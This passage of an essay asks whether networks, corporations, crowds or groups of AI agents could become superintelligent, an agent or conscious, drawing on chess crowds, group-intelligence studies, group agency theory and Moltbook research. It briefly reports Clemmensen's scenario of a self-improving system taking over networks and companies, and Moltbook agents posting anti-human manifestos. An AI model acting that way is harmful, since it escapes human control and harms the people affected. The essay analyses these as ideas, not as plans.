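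On their account, such systems work only because the people in them can perceive the world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. Farrell and his coauthor Cosma Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they write that markets and bureaucracies lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality. They accept that these institutions have made collective problem-solving possible on an unprecedented scale. They open by criticizing Vinge's 1993 vision, which they describe as AI rapidly becoming superintelligent, but they don't mention that he had also proposed a route made of people and networks, which is much closer to their own subject. Their view that large AI models are not agents in the making is harder to defend after the events of 2026, but their account of markets doesn't depend on it.

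### The case against

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argues in detail against calling companies superintelligent. He accepts that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On work that doesn't divide well, he puts their ability somewhere between subhuman and that of a very able person.

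Yudkowsky gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. It could pick its best player, but the rest of the staff would add little, and it would lose to the world champion. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than airplane design, and that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. He knows of no way to combine many people's strategic judgement into something better, as prediction markets (where people bet on future events) try to do with forecasts.

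He also lists advantages that a machine superintelligence could have over a corporation. It could run faster, rewrite its own basic algorithms and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could also work on a problem as one big brain with high internal bandwidth, whereas a company has to hire more people who then talk to one another. Vinge saw the same obstacle in people typing at keyboards.

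In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. A corporation had won at Go after all, but by building a machine that could play rather than by getting its employees to think together. Bostrom allowed for this when he distinguished what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do by first creating another form. A network might be poor at some kinds of thought and still invent something that excels at them. In that case, though, the network would have led to superhuman intelligence by Vinge's AI route.

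Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a related argument in a post called *Things That Are Not Superintelligences*. He wrote that no number of chimpanzees could form a team clever enough to learn to write, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could form one that beats a chess grandmaster. This is similar to Vinge's thought experiment about the dog, but it adds more minds instead of making one mind faster. The chimpanzee example is less decisive than it looks, because humans don't learn to write alone either. Large societies developed writing over many generations, so some of what seems to be individual human intelligence is already collective.

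Alexander returned to the subject in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang had compared the imagined AI that pursues one goal whatever the consequences with modern capitalism. Alexander agreed that both are "non-human optimizers", processes that push relentlessly toward some result, but he said evolution is one too. Evolution produced the eye without understanding anything, so a process can optimize powerfully without being intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

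Organizations can do things no individual can. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives several examples, which involve different kinds of gain. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but each patient gets the same quality of thought. A hospital can treat many more illnesses than any of its doctors could. Neither example shows that a group can understand something that none of its members could.

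Much of the dispute comes from different definitions. Hillis compares a corporation with one person on the tasks the corporation does best. Yudkowsky asks how it performs on the whole range of tasks, including those that can't be divided among people, while Bostrom compares a system with everything that exists today. Boeing is superhuman by Hillis's standard but not by the other two. Whether a corporation is called superintelligent still matters, because people draw conclusions from the word. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, notes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that some people use the comparison to argue for much tighter control of corporations, and others to argue that superintelligent AI is nothing to worry about.

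### Kasparov versus the World

There is also a factual disagreement about how far good organization can raise a group's performance on a problem that doesn't divide easily. Chess is a useful test because many people can analyze different lines of play at once, but somebody has to weigh the results and choose a single move.

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov began an online chess game against "the World". Anyone could vote, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four strong teenage players published recommendations, and voters could discuss the game in a forum. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

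Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that adding more people helps little. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues nearly the opposite, that the World team became stronger than any of its members. The team included no one as strong as Kasparov, and on one move 2.4% of its votes were for illegal moves. Yet it played so well that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning.

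He attributes this mainly to Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, who was 15 and the US women's champion. Krush collected the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies so that people didn't repeat each other's analysis. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time.

A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay was less impressed. He pointed out that with a day for each move, anyone can consult books and move the pieces around on a real board, so Kasparov lost much of his usual advantage. He thought two grandmasters analyzing together at that pace would be about equal to Kasparov and three would be favorites. On this view, the World played well because thousands of voters had the sense to follow a few experts. Nielsen replied that Krush had used contributions from many people. Kasparov was also following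 the World's discussion on the forum, which gave him another advantage and complicates both interpretations.

Later computer analysis showed that the game was still a theoretical draw after move 50. The World lost the draw on move 54, when it followed Krush's recommendation. The other three advisers had suggested moves that would have kept the draw. Trusting one coordinator had made the team much stronger, but it also meant that the voters' errors were no longer independent.

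More recent games have had mixed results. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The crowd had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move. The crowd came within 700 votes of losing a piece on move five, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. An online crowd also drew with Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11.

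A well-coordinated crowd can therefore play at about the level of the best individuals. That is still well below today's chess programs, and no crowd in these games played at a level beyond human reach.

### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Psychologists have tried to measure group intelligence more directly. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain with a general factor called *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

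A single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. Its correlation was only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Even the largest of these correlations corresponds to only about 17% of the variation in the factor.

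Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson challenged the result in a 2017 comment in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. They reanalyzed data from the published studies and ran simulations, and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was very weak. The factor explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks, and groups that made little effort could make a factor appear to exist by scoring badly on everything.

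Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, answered with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' individual skill did. The larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but two members of the original team worked on this analysis too, so a similar result from an unconnected team would be more convincing.

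Even if the factor is real, it doesn't show that groups are superhuman, because it only ranks them against one another, much as an IQ score ranks people. The best of several hundred small groups may still be worse at a task than one talented person. The tasks were also short exercises that ordinary people could do, so they couldn't reveal an ability that no human has.

The results may not apply to large networks. The groups in the 2021 analysis had about four members on average, few enough for everyone to get to know the others and have a turn to speak. If each of the 50,000 people who played Kasparov spoke for one minute, the meeting would last almost 35 days without a break. A network of that size has to rely on votes, rankings, moderators and people like Krush, none of which the laboratory groups needed.

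## What it would mean for a network to "wake up"

Vinge did not define "wake up", and the phrase can refer to three events. The network's performance might cross a threshold and then improve very quickly. The network might become a single agent that acts on its own goals. Or it might become conscious, so that being the network feels like something, as being a person does.

Superhuman intelligence, agency and consciousness don't guarantee one another. A market arrives at prices that no trader could calculate, but it has no goals. A chess program can play at a superhuman level without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. A gardening club's committee has goals and acts on them, but it may be no smarter than its members, and few people would call it conscious. A mouse is probably conscious but isn't superintelligent. Consciousness without agency is harder to find, but a patient waking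 from anesthesia may feel something for a moment before wanting or deciding anything.

### A threshold in performance

A network may need more than a large number of connections to wake up. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, said the telephone system would never wake up on reaching some critical density, even with billions of switches. He gave no reason, but the number of switches alone can't explain it, because a brain also consists of billions of fairly simple parts. A more likely reason is that a brain's connections change with experience in ways that make it better at things, while a telephone switch just goes on connecting calls.

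Dan Clemmensen, whom Broderick calls a systems expert, thought the Internet was missing a piece of software. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), he predicted a partnership between a computer system and one or more humans. The humans would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, and animate the results. He thought a joystick and a microphone would be fast enough for the human's input. Once the partnership was slightly better at technical invention than the cleverest human, he expected that it could rewrite its own software and, within hours, would be making optimal use of every computer on the Internet.

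Clemmensen illustrated this with a scenario he posted to an online discussion that October, *Re: What is Intelligence?* (1996). A student, probably at MIT, is programming at two in the morning. The student connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and a graphical display, and has the combined system improve itself, then the operating system and the student's hacking program. By about four o'clock the student is breaking into the campus network, by six the system is running across the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day the student owns a controlling interest in a collection of companies. Clemmensen expected a superintelligence based on the Internet before May 1, 2006.

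In the same discussion, Robin Hanson (1996) replied that people had half a century of experience with computers, and that growth had stayed fairly steady even though better computers had often helped to build better ones. He said Clemmensen needed a good explanation of why his scenario hadn't happened already. Clemmensen answered that the network had not yet reached critical mass, and that the last missing piece might be a particular program, acting as the "single seed" of a sudden change. Hanson thought this looked like wishful thinking, because machines had been joining the Internet for a long time with no visible takeoff, and programs of the kinds Clemmensen mentioned already existed.

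Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that size is enough, because every year of growth tested that idea again. It is weaker against the idea that the right program is missing, since the failure of existing software is little evidence about software that nobody has written. Clemmensen (1998) later conceded that history favored a gradual "swell" over his sudden "spike", but argued that history couldn't be a guide to something that can happen only once. By that argument, no amount of uneventful history could count against the theory. But he had also given a date, and it passed without a superintelligence.

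In this scenario, everyone except the student also contributes only a computer, which the student takes over without permission. Clemmensen believed that a large group is not much more intelligent than its most intelligent member. The scenario is closer to Vinge's interface route, in which one person becomes superhuman, than to a network waking up together with its users.

Bostrom later asked whether the Internet might become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He thought it conceivable that a web-based system could have everything it needed for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient", and would "blaze up with superintelligence" when somebody added it.

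It is hard to think what the ingredient would be if not AI. In Clemmensen's story, the student's program helps rewrite an operating system in a few hours and then outwit Wall Street. The student makes the decisions, but software that made this possible would already be a very powerful AI. Better tools for coordinating people are another candidate. Irina Krush's tree of chess moves greatly strengthened the World team against Kasparov, but the players still thought at human speed, and the tree didn't make anybody faster at inventing better trees. A direct link between brains might do more, though Vinge doubted that anyone could build one easily. If the ingredient is AI, the network supplies computers, data and perhaps money, and superhuman intelligence arrives by Vinge's first route. Bostrom also recognized that his scenario converges with the path through artificial general intelligence (AGI),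 meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do.

### Becoming one agent

A network could solve problems very well and still have no goals. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that to be an agent, a group must have something that works as beliefs, something that works as goals, and the ability to act on both. Its beliefs must also be reasonably consistent, because a group that accepts a statement and its opposite has no clear basis for acting.

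A group's votes can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three programmers will release a program only if it is both finished (*p*) and secure (*q*).

| | Finished (*p*) | Secure (*q*) | Finished and secure (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmer B | Yes | No | No |
| Programmer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the three programmers think the program is finished, most think it is secure, and most think it is not both. These majority views are inconsistent, but no single programmer holds all three.

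Changing the number of votes needed doesn't help. Two people accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both". If the group counts everyone equally and treats every statement by the same rule, it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because that means denying *p* and denying *q* while affirming "*p* and *q*". List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002. To be consistent whatever its members think, a group has to give up equal treatment of either members or statements.

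One solution is to vote only on *p* and *q* and deduce the rest. The programmers would then release the program, although two of the three think they shouldn't. List and Pettit consider this important because the group now has a judgement of its own, which nobody could infer from what most members think about that question. Another solution is to take a provisional vote, point out the contradiction, and ask the members to reconsider.

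Either method needs an agreed list of questions, a list of who may vote, a record of earlier decisions, and someone with the authority to rule that a new decision conflicts with an earlier one. A corporation has all of these. Its board has named members and keeps minutes, its officers must carry out what the board decides, and a court can settle what the company is committed to. Corporations still contradict themselves, often because people in different departments haven't spoken to each other, but they have a way to resolve the contradictions.

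The Internet as a whole has none of this machinery, though some groups on it do. A Wikipedia article has only one current text, so editors who disagree must eventually settle on some wording. Bitcoin's software goes further by getting thousands of computers to agree on a single record of who owns what, with no one in charge. But that record covers one narrow subject, and its rules work because a computer can check whether a payment is valid. Computers can't check most of what people argue about online in this way. To form one agent, the Internet would need something like a constitution, and most of its users would have to accept the results.

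Other researchers judge a group only by its behavior. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They exclude the trivial case of an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because that description fits any behavior and so can't predict what the group will do.

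The researchers tested the idea on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighed the benefits of pollution at home against the harm from total world pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming no change. When each country chose the median of its citizens' preferred levels, the single-agent model reduced the error by about 89%. Under a more elaborate system designed to give citizens an incentive to vote honestly, it reduced the error by 95%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did about 9% worse than assuming no change.

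Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is very simple, but it fits List and Pettit's view that the decision procedure matters. It also suggests a useful way to test a claim that the Internet wants something, by stating the goal and checking whether it predicts what the Internet does next.

### Becoming one mind

Supporters of the global brain view think that humanity and its communication networks form, or are becoming, one planetary information-processing system. In *Metaman*, published the same year as Vinge's essay, Gregory Stock described people and their technology as a single superorganism, with individual humans as its cells, libraries as its memory and the mass media as its consciousness. A reviewer, Kenneth Haygood, complained that Stock gave only the facts that supported his case.

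Global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, gives the comparison with the media some support. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once, much as a television network broadcasts information to millions of people. But each viewer already has a mind, and it isn't obvious why watching the same program should create another one.

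Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, proposed a mechanism for the global brain. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen compared web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses, and described rules by which the web could learn from its users. If people often went from page A to page B, the links in both directions would grow stronger. If they then went on to page C, the web would create a direct link from A to C. In a small experiment with 150 common English nouns, links between related words grew stronger as people browsed.

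This is a real form of learning, and websites that recommend products or videos now do something similar with records of what people click. However, each company runs its own system for its own purposes, so the result looks more like many small brains than one. Heylighen's version is also gradual, with no moment at which the web wakes up, and it doesn't require the web to feel anything.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel addressed feeling in a 2015 paper, *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists hold that everything, including the mind, is physical, so consciousness must come from matter organized in the right way. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious and would say the same of an intelligent alien with a very different body. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and talk and behave intelligently, but have millions of tiny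 insects in their heads instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, then something made of separate creatures can be conscious.

He then points out that the United States has much of what materialists usually look for in a conscious being. Its people exchange vast amounts of information. As a unit, the country monitors its surroundings, defends itself, takes in resources and makes statements about its own condition. He thinks materialists should take seriously the implication that the country could be conscious, though someone who finds that absurd may prefer to doubt materialism.

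The argument fits the Internet less well than it fits a country. People online exchange even more information than a country's residents do, but the Internet as a whole doesn't defend a border or make official statements. The Internet is a good candidate for consciousness if consciousness depends on how much information the parts exchange, but a weaker one than the United States if it depends on responding to the world as a unit.

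Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory lets a materialist accept that the aliens are conscious but deny that the country is. The theory ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. It also holds that conscious systems cannot overlap, so if one possible system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. The parts of a brain affect one another far more intensely than two people do by talking, so under the theory each person is conscious and the group is not. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch applied this reasoning to the citizens of the United States.

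Integrated information theory also makes an alarming prediction. If the links between people became so dense that the network had a higher Φ than any one brain, the network would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious as individuals. This is close to Vinge's suggestion that the bandwidth of a connection might mark the boundary between self and other, and to the colony mind in *Vacuum Flowers*. It is also a reason to be suspicious of the theory, because one slightly faster cable could in principle end the individual consciousness of billions of people while they went on talking as before. Scientists disagree strongly about the theory, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Its answer about the Internet is clear but depends on its most disputed rule.

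### Networks without people

Recent work has looked at networks made up of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) rather than people. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it individually. They call this "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the job and divides it up. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then combines the results into a report that no single agent could have produced alone. They expect such groups to form for economic reasons, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model costs too much for routine work. AI agents also have advantages over people when working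 in groups. They can exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of the same model, and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly.

The change could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. That program would closely resemble Clemmensen's missing piece of software, but it would connect AI systems that are already capable, which makes a jump easier to believe. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people might not notice the change right away.

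Part of their case has weakened since they made it. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but by late 2026 the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The better single models become, the less likely general intelligence is to appear first in a group. Groups may still be cheaper, or more capable than their members.

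Moltbook, a discussion site that admits only AI agents, seemed to be an early example. It opened on January 28, 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that much of this came from people. Security researchers discovered that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and journalists found that people could post as any agent. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so Li estimated how much they did by themselves from how regularly they posted. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts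 every four hours, give or take one hour, scores about 0.25, and the score rises when a person prompts the agent at irregular times.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests that they ran by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human prompting. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The percentages are rough because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. The scores also showed no relation to other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. But after a 44-hour shutdown, the irregular agents came back first, as one would expect if people were watching over them.

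Humans influence even a perfectly regular agent. *When Agents Talk*, a June 2026 study of Moltbook, notes that human-written files set out each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether the agents on Moltbook, by then more than two million, could think together. The researchers posted 2,158 very hard exam questions from disguised accounts, and 98.4% got no comments. The discussion reached the right answer on 0.14% of the questions, while two of the models that commonly powered the agents scored 7.0% and 15.7% working alone. On the 35 questions that got comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, while the same two models scored 14.3% and 20.0%.

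Easier tasks showed that the problem was getting agents to respond, since they could evidently combine information from others when they did. The researchers posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. Ninety-three problems got no outside reply, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. The researchers also started 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to post the next number, and 35 got no response.

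This is good evidence that putting millions of capable agents on one site doesn't make them a superhuman group. It is weaker evidence of what they could do if someone organized them, because nobody had told them to answer, and people on a forum would probably ignore most of 2,158 exam questions too.

Other studies found more social order than problem-solving. *MoltNet*, which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they adopted and enforced the norms of their communities but had little real dialogue. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, another large-scale analysis of the site, found many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. *Autoreflection*, a study from August 2026, describes some replies as substantial but cites a finding by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues that 88.8% of comments were shallow.

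Vinge's network route includes the users in the mind that wakes up, so a network made only of AI agents is instead a version of his first route, with many programs in place of one. It differs from Digital Gaia because it doesn't grow out of everyday objects. Vinge's first-mover argument doesn't apply to it, since it lacks the human minds the argument relied on. Moltbook was closer to the network route than its publicity suggested, because so many people were secretly taking part.

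Tomašev and colleagues also consider a mixed case, in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow tasks, such as physical work. They would still count this as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". It would also fit the wording of Vinge's network route, since people and computers would together form the superhuman system, although the people would have no say in its purpose.
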